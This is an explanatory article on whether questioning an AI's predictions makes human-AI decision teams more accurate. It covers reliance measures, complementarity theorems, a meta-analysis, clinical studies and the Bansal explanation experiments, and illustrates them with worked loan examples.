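# Does Questioning an AI's Predictions Make Human-AI Teams More Accurate?

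## How people decide with AI advice, and how it is measured

In an AI-assisted decision, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice. Doctors, judges and bank staff all make such decisions. For example, a program might estimate how likely a patient is to return to hospital, and the doctor, who is responsible for the outcome, accepts or rejects the estimate. The hope is that the person and the program make different mistakes, so each can correct some of the other's. It may help to let the person question the AI by changing its inputs, asking for its reasons, arguing with it or checking its evidence. Experiments can test whether this works, but their results are hard to interpret without knowing what was measured.

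He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, asked participants to act as loan officers. (XAI, or explainable AI, is a family of methods for showing why a model made a prediction.) Each participant saw eleven facts about an applicant, including income, the size of the loan and whether the applicant had a credit history. An AI predicted "credit worthy" or "not credit worthy", and the participant made the final decision using the same two labels. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, also use credit assessment as an example, in which the AI might contribute by drawing quickly on vast amounts of data and the person by picking out sensitive cases.

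### Beating both members of the team

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, set a demanding standard for such teams. A team shows complementary performance when the person and the AI together are more accurate than the person alone and than the AI alone:

team accuracy > max(person's accuracy, AI's accuracy)

Suppose a loan officer working alone judges 65 of 100 applications correctly, and the AI judges 70 correctly. To be more accurate than either alone, the officer with the AI's help must get at least 71 right.

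A team that gets 68 right has beaten the unaided officer, who gets 65, but not the AI, which gets 70. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call beating the unaided person "human augmentation" and keep the term "human–AI synergy" for complementary performance. Augmentation is a sensible goal where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, but it is a weak sign of good judgement. Steyvers and Kumar point out that when the AI is more accurate than the person, the person can achieve it by always following the AI's advice, which would take our officer from 65 to 70 without reading any files.

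Agreeing with the AI more often is even weaker evidence of improved accuracy. A new interface might lead officers to accept 90 out of 100 predictions instead of 75. The increase doesn't show which predictions they accepted, and the extra 15 could all be wrong.

Complementary performance has limits as a measure. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, note that nobody can calculate it until the right answers are known, so it can't help a loan officer decide a pending application. It also only compares the team with the person and the AI working alone, so a team can meet the definition and still perform poorly. For example, a team that gets 58 loans in 100 right qualifies if the person alone gets 55 and the AI 56. The definition also ignores the size of the gain and the time and effort it took, which both matter when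 the proposal is to have people question every prediction.

### Answering twice

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. A person who does neither shows appropriate reliance.

A person's final answer alone is poor evidence of any of these. For example, if the AI wrongly predicts "credit worthy" and a loan officer approves the loan, the officer may have intended to refuse it and changed their mind because of the prediction, or might have approved it anyway.

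To tell these apart, researchers split the decision into two stages. The person answers alone, then sees the AI's advice and may revise the answer. The procedure comes from research on how people take advice from one another, where psychologists call it the judge-advisor system. In He and colleagues' loan experiment, participants labelled each application, rated their confidence and named the three facts that mattered most to them before seeing the AI's prediction. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used this procedure or a longer version of it.

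Two-stage experiments, in which people answer before and after seeing the AI's advice, are less realistic. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, analysed one-stage decisions instead, partly because many real decisions include no unaided first answer. A loan officer, for example, may open a file that already shows the AI's score. Schoeffer and colleagues also warn that people may anchor on their first answer, sticking to it because they have already given it. A two-stage experiment could therefore understate how readily the same people would follow the AI at work.

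### RAIR and RSR

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turned the two answers into a pair of measures. Take the 100 loan applications again and sort them by who was right at the start:

- officer and AI both right: 50
- only the AI right: 20
- only the officer right: 15
- both wrong: 15

The totals match the earlier figures of 65 for the officer and 70 for the AI. Because there are only two labels, the officer and the AI disagree on 35 applications, the 20 and the 15 in the middle of the list.

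Relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which an officer switches to the AI's answer when the officer was wrong at first and the AI was right. There are 20 such applications here, so an officer who switches on 14 of them has a RAIR of 14/20, or 70%.

Relative positive self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the officer keeps a correct initial answer when the AI is wrong. The officer was initially right and the AI wrong on 15 applications, so an officer who keeps the original answer on 9 of them has an RSR of 9/15, or 60%.

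If the officer leaves the other 65 answers alone, the final score is 50 + 14 + 9 = 73, which is complementary performance by a margin of three loans.

Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. Schemmer and colleagues explain that if the officer writes "credit worthy", the AI predicts the same and the officer changes nothing, no observer can tell whom the officer relied on. The measures also leave out cases where both were wrong and the person ends up right, which Schemmer and colleagues regard as a matter of collaboration more than of reliance. This second omission is particularly relevant to questioning, because an officer who argues over a prediction might find that both had misread the file. The team's accuracy would rise, but RAIR and RSR would not change. The measures have a further gap in tasks with more than two answers, where a person and the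 AI can disagree and both be wrong. This could happen in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which uses the same two formulas, because participants chose among common cold, influenza and dengue.

Researchers do not agree on terms, so the same word can refer to different counts. Raees and Papangelis found ten papers that compare only the final answer with the AI's advice, ten that use the scheme of Schemmer and colleagues, and two that use a third scheme. The officer above ends up with the AI's wrong answer on 21 applications: 15 where both were wrong from the start and 6 where the officer abandoned a correct answer. Researchers who look only at final answers would count all 21 as over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues would count only the 6. They defend the narrower count partly on ethical grounds, arguing that it matters whether the AI led someone away from a correct answer or the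 person could not have solved the case alone. In the third scheme, a person who starts out wrong and switches to the AI's correct answer shows "beneficial over-reliance".

### Why agreement cannot separate judgement from deference

Schoeffer and colleagues use an example of ten decisions to show that the same rate of agreement with an AI can lead to different levels of accuracy. The AI is right on seven decisions, and the person follows it on seven, so the rate of agreement is 70%. If these are the same seven, the person has overridden all three errors and the final accuracy is 100%. If the person follows the AI on all three of its errors and on only four of its correct answers, accuracy is 40%. Scores of 80% and 60% are also possible.

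The same thing happens with the 100 loans. Four imaginary officers give the same first answers, 65 of them right, and change an answer only when the AI disagrees with it.

| Officer | Switches when the AI is right (of 20) | Switches when the AI is wrong (of 15) | Final answers matching the AI | RAIR | RSR | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14 | 6 | 85 | 70% | 60% | 73 |
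| Ben | 11 | 9 | 85 | 55% | 40% | 67 |
| Carla, who always follows the AI | 20 | 15 | 100 | 100% | 0% | 70 |
| David, who never changes an answer | 0 | 0 | 65 | 0% | 100% | 65 |

Ana and Ben agree with the AI equally often. They also have the same switch fraction, which He and colleagues define as the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. Each switches in 20 of 35 disagreements. Yet Ana outperforms the AI, while Ben does worse than it. Ben switches at about the same rate whether the AI is right or wrong.

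Final accuracy can also mislead. Carla gets five more loans right than David without exercising any judgement. An interface can raise accuracy merely by making people follow the AI more, provided the AI is good enough. Schoeffer and colleagues give this as a reason to look at accuracy and reliance together.

RAIR and RSR are most useful as a pair. If someone switches to the AI's answer in a fixed share of disagreements, regardless of who is right, their RAIR will equal that share and their RSR will equal the remainder, so the two will add up to about 100%. Carla and David both total exactly 100%, Ben 95%, and Ana 130%. If a new interface raises RAIR by ten points and lowers RSR by ten, people are deferring to the AI more but are no better at judging when it is right. An interface that improves their judgment has to raise the sum.

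People are likely to defer to AI advice because of automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion and ignore information that contradicts it. Psychologists attribute this bias to a preference for the least mental effort, a belief that the machine is the better analyst, and a tendency to work less hard when sharing a task with a person or machine. It leads people to act on bad advice and to miss problems that the system failed to flag. Some people instead discount an algorithm's advice, particularly after seeing it make mistakes, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion.

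### What the AI can show, and what a person can ask

Most attempts to improve these numbers give the person more than a prediction. The simplest addition is a confidence score, the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct, as in "credit worthy, 83%".

Other displays show which parts of the case most influenced the prediction. LIME, a common method for text, makes many small changes to the input, records how the prediction changes and fits a simple model to the results. The interface can then highlight the most influential words. Schemmer and colleagues used LIME this way to mark words in hotel reviews that an AI had classed as genuine or fake. SHAP works similarly for a table of facts like the loan form. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players to give each fact a positive or negative weight for its share in the prediction. An officer might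 see that a missing credit history counted strongly towards "not credit worthy" and that a high income counted slightly against it.

A counterfactual describes what would have to change for the prediction to flip. For a refused loan applicant, that change might be borrowing a certain amount less.

All of these are facts about the model. A SHAP weight can accurately describe why the AI called an applicant creditworthy even if the applicant is not. Verifiability is a separate property, the extent to which an explanation lets the user check whether the AI's answer is correct. An explanation can be clear and faithful to the model but still have low verifiability.

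Any of this information can come as a static explanation, which the user reads beside the prediction and cannot question, or as an interactive explanation, which the user can steer. Experimenters have tried several kinds of interactive explanation. With a what-if tool, the officer edits the application, perhaps raising the income or halving the loan, and sees how the prediction changes. Another interface lets the officer ask, by picking from a menu or typing, which facts mattered most in this case or how income affects creditworthiness in general. An officer who has already reached a different answer can argue with the AI, setting the reasons for refusing against the AI's reasons for approving. When checking evidence, the officer focuses less on the prediction and compares the AI's evidence for and against the loan with the file and with their own judgement. In open conversation with a language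 model, the officer can ask anything in any order, but the model's answers may shift towards the officer's own opinion.

In the best-known study in this field, Bansal and colleagues tested none of these. Participants could only read the confidence scores, highlighted words or written reasons they were shown.

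## When a team can be more accurate than both its members

Questioning an AI can make a team more accurate only if it changes some of the person's final answers, and mostly for the better. Simple arithmetic shows which answers matter. Take a task with two options, such as approving or refusing a loan, and assume that a person who has reached the same answer as the AI keeps it. The four groups from the earlier loan example then contribute as follows:

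- Both right: the team is right.
- Only the AI right: the team is right if the person switches, which happens at the rate RAIR.
- Only the person right: the team is right if the person holds firm, which happens at the rate RSR.
- Both wrong: the team is wrong.

Adding these up, with P standing for a group's share of all cases, gives:

team accuracy = P(both right) + P(only AI right) × RAIR + P(only person right) × RSR

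The AI's own accuracy is P(both right) + P(only AI right). Subtracting it from the team's accuracy shows that the team beats the AI when

P(only person right) × RSR > P(only AI right) × (1 − RAIR)

The left side is the AI's errors that the person corrects. The right side is the good advice that the person rejects. The same subtraction for the person, whose accuracy is P(both right) + P(only person right), shows that the team beats the person when

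P(only AI right) × RAIR > P(only person right) × (1 − RSR)

Here the person must gain more from good advice than they lose by giving up correct answers.

### One hundred cases

Suppose that out of 100 cases, the person and the AI are both right on 65, only the AI is right on 15, only the person is right on 10, and both are wrong on 10. Working alone, the AI would get 80 right and the person 75. The table compares three ways the person might handle the 25 disagreements. The fractions are averages over many people.

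| | RAIR | RSR | Right where only the AI was right (of 15) | Right where only the person was right (of 10) | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70% | 60% | 10.5 | 6 | 81.5 |
| More deference | 90% | 20% | 13.5 | 2 | 80.5 |
| Better discrimination | 85% | 70% | 12.75 | 7 | 84.75 |

Suppose the first row describes people who see only a prediction, and the other two describe people who can question it. In the second row, the AI's replies persuade people whether or not the AI is right. People accept more good advice, which gains three cases, but also abandon more of their own correct answers, which loses four. The team still beats the AI by half a case, but questioning has made the team less accurate. In the third row, the replies help people tell good advice from bad, and the team gains 3.25 cases.

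More deference to the AI can raise a team's accuracy even if people get no better at telling when the AI is right. If RAIR rose from 70% to 90% and RSR fell by the same 20 points, to 40%, the team's score would rise by one point, to 82.5.

Under the formula, the team can score at most 90, which it reaches if the person resolves every disagreement correctly. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, uses this case-by-case best as the standard for complementarity and proves that a team that only picks one of its members' answers cannot beat it. Even the team scoring 84.75 falls short of that standard. Most experiments use an easier standard, the better member's overall score, which here is 80. To score above 90, the team would have to correct some of the cases that both members got wrong, which the formula assumes never happens.

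### How far the errors overlap

The ceiling depends on how much the two members' errors overlap, as well as on their accuracy scores. An AI that scores 80 and a person who scores 75 may get mostly different cases wrong, or nearly the same ones. The next table changes only the overlap, keeping both scores fixed, with a RAIR of 70% and an RSR of 60%.

| Both wrong | Both right | Only AI right | Only person right | Ceiling | Team score |
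|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 25 | 20 | 100 | 84.5 |
| 5 | 60 | 20 | 15 | 95 | 83 |
| 10 | 65 | 15 | 10 | 90 | 81.5 |
| 20 | 75 | 5 | 0 | 80 | 78.5 |

If the two made their mistakes independently, they would be expected to share five errors (20% of 25%). In the bottom row, the person is never right when the AI is wrong, so questioning the AI can't raise that team above 80 unless it uncovers shared errors, and the best policy is to accept everything the AI recommends.

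Medical diagnosis is one field where people and AI make different errors. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 written patient cases and more than 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians. They asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for the five most likely diagnoses in each case. The models missed the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and an individual physician listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases. Individual physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models listed it in 31% to 51% of those. For the model that missed the fewest, a physician listed the correct diagnosis when the model did not in roughly one case in ten overall.

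When a physician and a model were both wrong, they were less likely to put the same wrong diagnosis first than two models were. Zöller and colleagues took advantage of this by merging the lists of diagnoses with a weighted scoring rule, and one physician merged with one model did better than either alone. Nobody discussed anything with the AI, so the result shows that combining diagnoses can improve accuracy, but not whether discussion would. The possible gain has probably changed since then, because the models date from 2023 and early 2024, and a stronger model may leave fewer cases that only the physician gets right. The cases also came from an educational platform whose editors may have favoured interesting ones, and Zöller and colleagues regard their gains as an upper limit on what clinics could expect.

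### What people do with the disagreements

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides real values for the formula. It pooled over 41,000 two-option decisions from ten datasets, on tasks that included spotting skin cancer, deepfakes and fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of cases, only the AI was right, and people took its advice in 34% of those. In another 13%, only the person was right, and people kept their answer in 80% of those.

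The AI was right in 77% of cases, including 21% where the person was wrong, so both were right in 56%. Only the person was right in 13%. People accepted the AI's advice in 34% of the cases where only the AI was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where only they were right. The formula then gives 56 + 21 × 0.34 + 13 × 0.80, or about 73.5%, which is better than the 69% people would score alone but worse than the AI. If people had kept their own correct answers just as often, they would have needed to accept good advice about half the time, instead of a third, to overtake the AI.

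Berger and colleagues tested a procedure without advice. A person and the AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. This was more accurate than the usual practice of showing people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. When the AI was right in a disagreement, the second person sided with it 71% of the time, twice the rate at which advised people accepted it. But the second person rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, because people tended to get the same cases wrong as the AI. The procedure also needs a second person for between a fifth and a half of cases. It is still a useful comparison for any questioning interface, since a second opinion may be a better use of the time than a longer discussion with the AI.

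Their analysis also measures separately how well people distinguish good advice from bad and how willing they are to accept advice in general. Some of the datasets had versions in which the AI explained its answer. The explanations did not consistently help people distinguish good advice from bad, nor did they consistently make people more or less willing to accept advice.

### Eight patterns and seven clinical studies

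Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, drop the assumption that people keep answers they share with the AI. They record whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were each right, which gives eight possible patterns. The right-hand column below shows how the 100 cases divide among these patterns at the starting point of 70% and 60%.

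| Person first | AI | Final | Name of the pattern | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | detrimental reliance | 10 |
| wrong | wrong | right | beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| wrong | right | wrong | detrimental self-reliance | 4.5 |
| wrong | right | right | beneficial over-reliance | 10.5 |
| right | wrong | wrong | detrimental over-reliance | 4 |
| right | wrong | right | beneficial self-reliance | 6 |
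| right | right | wrong | detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| right | right | right | beneficial reliance | 65 |

The outcome depends on two comparisons between rows, which Campagner and colleagues call human correction and algorithmic correction. Human correction, the condition derived above for beating the AI, holds when beneficial self-reliance is more common than detrimental self-reliance (here 6 against 4.5), meaning that people who overrule the AI are right more often than not. Algorithmic correction, the condition for beating the person, holds when beneficial over-reliance is more common than detrimental over-reliance (here 10.5 against 4). Campagner and colleagues prove that if people keep the answers they share with the AI, a team shows synergy (their word for complementary performance) exactly when both conditions hold. If the AI is the more accurate member, human correction is enough,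 because a team that beats the stronger member also beats the weaker one. If the person is more accurate, algorithmic correction is enough.

When people do change shared answers, both margins must exceed the number of shared right answers they make wrong minus the number of shared errors they correct. This requirement is easier to meet if people correct more answers than they make wrong.

Appropriate reliance, loosely defined, doesn't guarantee that a team will be more accurate than both its members. Campagner and colleagues define it as accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice more often than not, so that RAIR and RSR both exceed 50%. A person at 55% on each would meet this definition, but the team would score 78.75 in the 100 cases, less than the AI alone.

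They then applied the framework to seven clinical studies in which clinicians diagnosed a case, saw an AI's answer and gave a final diagnosis. Five studies used a simulated AI, with advice the researchers had prepared. The RAIR and RSR figures below are calculated from the published counts.

| Task | AI | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
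| Heart traces (ECG) | simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |
| Spinal X-rays | real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |

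The team was more accurate than both its members in the last three studies, the only ones where clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and human correction failed every time. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They suggest that a strong AI makes users rely on it too much and stop catching its mistakes, and they recommend ways of slowing users down.

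In the four failures, clinicians relied on the AI too little, not too much. They caught most of its mistakes, keeping 85% to 91% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. But when the AI was right and they were wrong, they switched to its answer only 16% to 41% of the time. In the knee study, this happened on 284 occasions, and the clinician switched on 46 of them. If clinicians had switched on a third of those occasions instead of a sixth, the team would have been more accurate than the AI. An interface designed to make these clinicians more sceptical could have made the problem worse.

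A strong AI makes synergy harder because it leaves people few errors to catch and a lot of good advice to reject, so a habit of sticking to one's own answer hurts accuracy more. The seven studies don't test whether a strong AI also changes how people behave, because they differ in task, specialty and much else. Testing that would require giving similar clinicians AIs of different strength on the same cases.

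The successful studies also show that people can correct errors they share with the AI. In the X-ray study, clinicians corrected 10 of the 14 cases that they and the AI had both got wrong, but they also changed 16 of the 177 that both had got right to wrong answers. In the colitis study, changes to answers on which the clinicians and the AI had agreed accounted for slightly more than half of the team's small gain over clinicians alone.

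### Why a fixed rule isn't enough

A person might hope to avoid judging each disagreement by adopting a policy, such as giving the AI's opinion a certain weight. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, proved that fixed weights can never produce complementary performance. They divide cases into types and give the person and the algorithm an average error on each type. The team's error on a type is a mixture of the two. If the person's opinion always has weight *w*, the team's overall error is

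*w* × person's error + (1 − *w*) × algorithm's error

which is an average of two numbers and so can't be lower than both. The same thing happens in the 100 cases. Someone who switches in a fixed share *r* of disagreements, whoever is right, scores 65 + 15*r* + 10(1 − *r*), or 75 + 5*r*. That lies between the person's 75 and the AI's 80 for every value of *r*.

The weight therefore has to vary with who is likely to be right, and the two members have to be good at different things. In an example from Donahue and colleagues, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5 and are off by 0.75 grades on average, while the algorithm is off by 0.5. The doctors give their own view a weight of 25% for one type of patient and 75% for a second, equally common type.

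| | Doctor's error, types 1 and 2 | Algorithm's error, types 1 and 2 | Team's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar strengths | 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Contrasting strengths | 1.15 and 0.35 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.45 |

The doctors behave identically in both rows, but their sensible weighting lets the team beat the algorithm's 0.5 only in the second, because their advantage on type 2 is large enough there.

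Donahue and colleagues turn this into an exact condition. When the algorithm is better on average, the team beats it if

(person's average error − algorithm's average error) × average weight on the person < Cov(weight on the person, algorithm's excess error − person's excess error)

A member's excess error is how much worse than usual it does on a given type of case. Cov, the covariance, measures how strongly the weight varies with the difference between the two members' excess errors. In the example, the left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 in both rows. The right side is 0.10 when the members have similar strengths and 0.175 when their strengths contrast.

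If one member is at least as good on every type of case, no weighting can make the team more accurate than that member, which is a real possibility as AI systems improve. A team that achieves complementary performance must also do no better than the person alone on at least one type of case. In the example, the error for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46 when doctors start using the algorithm. Both results assume that the team's error on each type lies between its members' errors, so they don't apply if a discussion leads to an answer better than either member's.

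A more flexible policy would use how sure each member is about the case at hand. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, show that this isn't safe either, even if both members are calibrated (for example, 80% of the loans to which a member gives an 80% chance of repayment are repaid). For any fixed rule that turns the members' probabilities into a yes or no, there are situations in which it does worse than the least accurate member, unless it essentially always follows the same member. Such rules include averaging the probabilities, following whoever is more confident, and taking a majority vote.

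A made-up set of 100 loans shows how that can happen:

| AI's estimate | Officer's estimate | Loans | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 |

Both members are calibrated. Each gives 80% to 50 loans, of which 40 are repaid, and 40% to the other 50, of which 20 are repaid. If each approves the loans it rates above 50%, each makes 70 correct decisions. If the team instead follows whoever is more confident, it approves every loan on which the two disagree, because 80% is further from 50% than 40% is. Those loans all default, so the team makes only 60 correct decisions. Averaging the two estimates gives 60% for the same loans, so the team would still approve them. A member's 80% estimate is accurate on average across all the loans that receive it, but it can be badly wrong for the loans on which the other member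 disagrees.

This theorem is broader than Campagner and colleagues suggest. They describe it as applying to rules that depend on the members' overall accuracy, but it also rules out policies that use a well-calibrated probability for each case.

Peng and colleagues identify three ways a team can be more accurate than both its members. One member can make all the decisions, with the other stepping in only when completely certain. Independent errors also help, which is why a majority vote of independent jurors can be more accurate than a single juror. Finally, the team can learn how the two members' answers relate to each other and to the truth. In the loan example, a manager with records of past disagreements would see that all those loans defaulted, refuse loans the two members disagree about, and make 80 correct decisions.

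Questioning could help by adding information. The theorem covers rules that use only the probabilities. An officer who asks why the AI predicted 80% may learn that its prediction didn't account for a recent job loss. The theorem doesn't apply to a decision that uses this information, but the decision won't necessarily be better. If the AI's reply only makes it sound more confident, the officer is still deciding based on confidence.

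### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of earlier experiments in a meta-analysis that shows how often teams have met these conditions. They screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. These papers contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. To combine results from different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the spread of the scores and corrects for small samples.

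On average, teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than their better member alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The AI helped people, but following the stronger member would have helped more. Losses were concentrated in tasks where people choose from a set of options (*g* = −0.27). Tasks where people create something, such as text or images, showed a gain (*g* = 0.19), but with only 34 comparisons it could be due to chance.

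Teams beat both members by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when it outperformed people. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) that used the same interface for several tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In classifying bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI again 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

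That may be right, but stubbornness alone could produce a similar pattern. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people accepted 34% of good advice and kept 80% of their own correct answers, and the formula put the team 3.5 points below the AI. If the two members' strengths were swapped, so that only the person was right in 21% of cases and only the AI in 13%, and people's habits stayed the same, the team would score 77.2%, just above the person's 77%. People who mostly trust themselves lose less when they are the stronger member, even if they are no better at recognising good advice. This effect is too small to explain a jump like the one with the bird photographs, where people must have been choosing well.

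Neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected whether teams beat their better member. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to focus less on them and more on how people and AI divide the work. The finding is only indirect evidence about questioning, because the study features they list include whether an AI gave an explanation but not whether people could question it. Results also varied greatly between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that some features matter only in combination, but they had too few studies to test this.

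In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the average is weak evidence about other arrangements. The analysis also included only tasks that people and AI can each do alone. Tests for publication bias found no sign of it in the comparison with the better member. They did find signs of it in the comparison with people alone, so the figure of 0.64 may be too high.

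The studies are also old by the standards of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the studies from 2022 and 2023, analyzed alone, show no clear average loss or gain. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) introduced an automated version of the meta-analysis that adds new studies as they appear, and it again finds that teams do significantly better than people alone and significantly worse than the better member.

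*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) challenges the finding on explanations more specifically. It re-examined all 74 papers and found that participants were told the right answer after each case in only ten. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice and no feedback, so participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. The manager in the loan example had this knowledge of joint behaviour.

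Teams performed 0.31 worse than their better member when people received explanations without feedback, and 0.30 better when they received both. Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Explanations may become useful once people have seen which kinds accompany wrong answers. The evidence is thin, however, because the 0.30 figure comes from 24 comparisons and its margin of error includes zero. No study gave feedback to only some of its participants, so the ten papers may differ from the rest in some other way that explains the result.

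## The Bansal experiments: explanations that could not be questioned

Before Bansal and colleagues ran their experiments, the case for explanations looked strong. In tasks from medical diagnosis to house pricing, people did better when an AI gave reasons for its recommendations. But those studies had mostly asked whether the team beat the unaided person. Bansal and colleagues went back to the published figures and compared the team with the AI alone. Three of their examples:

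| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting a person's income category (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

In the first row, the team scored more than 23 points higher than the unaided person but 12 points lower than the AI. Every study in their table had the same pattern. They knew of one possible exception, a 2005 study of book recommendations, but it had not compared explanations with anything simpler, such as the system's own rating.

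Bansal and colleagues saw two possible reasons. The AIs were so much more accurate than the people that there may have been few AI errors a person could catch. The interfaces and payments may also have led people to rely on a simple habit, such as always trusting the AI. They therefore designed experiments in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, which gives a team the best chance of beating both its members. If explanations didn't help there, they were unlikely to help when one member was much more accurate than the other.

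### Matching the AI to the people

The experiments used three tasks. In two, participants judged whether a beer or book review was mostly positive or negative. In the third, they answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, each with four options. The AI was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that the researchers trained further for each task.

Pilot participants working alone were right on 87% of beer reviews, 85% of book reviews and 67% of LSAT questions. The researchers then chose the test cases so that the AI's accuracy would be close to the participants'. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews in each set (84%) and on 13 of the 20 LSAT questions (65%).

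The participants were 1,626 crowd workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, with roughly 100 in each condition. After every answer, they learned whether they were right. For reviews, they earned five cents per correct answer, plus 50 cents if they got more than 90% right or a dollar if they got more than 95%. Someone who copied the AI, which was right 84% of the time, could not earn either bonus. The LSAT bonuses had lower thresholds, paying one, two and three dollars at 30%, 50% and 85%, so someone who copied the AI would have missed only the largest.

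The conditions were:

- **Unaided.** Participants saw only the review or question.
- **Confidence.** They also saw the AI's answer and its confidence score.
- **Top answer explained.** The interface added reasons for the AI's answer. For reviews, LIME highlighted the words that had most influenced the prediction.
- **Top two explained.** Participants saw reasons for the AI's answer and for its second choice, in different colours.
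- **Adaptive.** The interface explained only the top answer when the AI was confident and the top two when it was not.
- **Adaptive, expert-written.** The same rule applied, but a person supplied the reasons.

The adaptive version was based on a pilot study in which showing both sides helped when the AI was wrong but not when it was right. For the reviews, the confidence threshold was about 89%, which split each set of 50 in half. The AI made seven of its eight mistakes in the less confident half.

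For the reviews, one of the researchers created the "expert" explanations by picking out the most convincing phrase on each side. For the LSAT, no software could produce reasonable explanations, so people wrote them all and the study had no separate AI-written version. A researcher shortened the explanations of correct answers in a test-preparation book to at most two sentences, then wrote arguments for the wrong options in the same tone and at the same length. Participants therefore read a competent argument for the AI's choice even when it was wrong.

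None of the conditions let participants question the AI.

### Confidence alone did as well

On beer reviews, unaided participants scored 82% and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%, and people who also saw reasons for the top answer scored 88%. In all three tasks, people in every team condition were more accurate than both the unaided participants and the AI. Compared with unaided participants, those who saw the AI's answer and confidence without reasons scored 20.1% higher in relative terms on the LSAT but only 2.2% higher on book reviews.

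Teams could therefore achieve complementary performance with a very simple display, and none of the explanations, including the adaptive and expert-written ones, significantly improved on it.

A study can miss a real effect if it is too small, but a later re-analysis makes this unlikely for the reviews. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) estimated how much each type of explanation changed accuracy. The estimates ranged from 0 to +1 percentage point on book reviews and from −2 to 0 on beer reviews, with all confidence intervals between −3 and +2. Explaining the top two answers for beer reviews had the worst result, making people slightly but reliably less accurate.

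Guo and colleagues also asked whether the explanations contained anything useful. They calculated how well an ideal statistician could guess the truth from the answers people gave without explanations, and how much better the statistician could do if also given the explanations. For the reviews, where the explanations highlighted words people could already read, such as "delicious", the improvement was close to zero, with the partial exception of top-answer explanations for books.

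More generally, in their framework, an explanation computed from the case and the prediction can't tell an ideal reasoner anything new, because the reasoner could already have extracted it from the case. Such an explanation can help real people only by drawing their attention to something they had missed or misjudged. The same should be true of answers a user gets by questioning the model, unless those answers bring in knowledge from outside the case.

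### Gains and losses that cancelled out

The overall effect was small because two larger effects partly offset each other. On beer reviews and the LSAT, Bansal and colleagues found that explaining the AI's top answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. People agreed with the AI more often in both cases.

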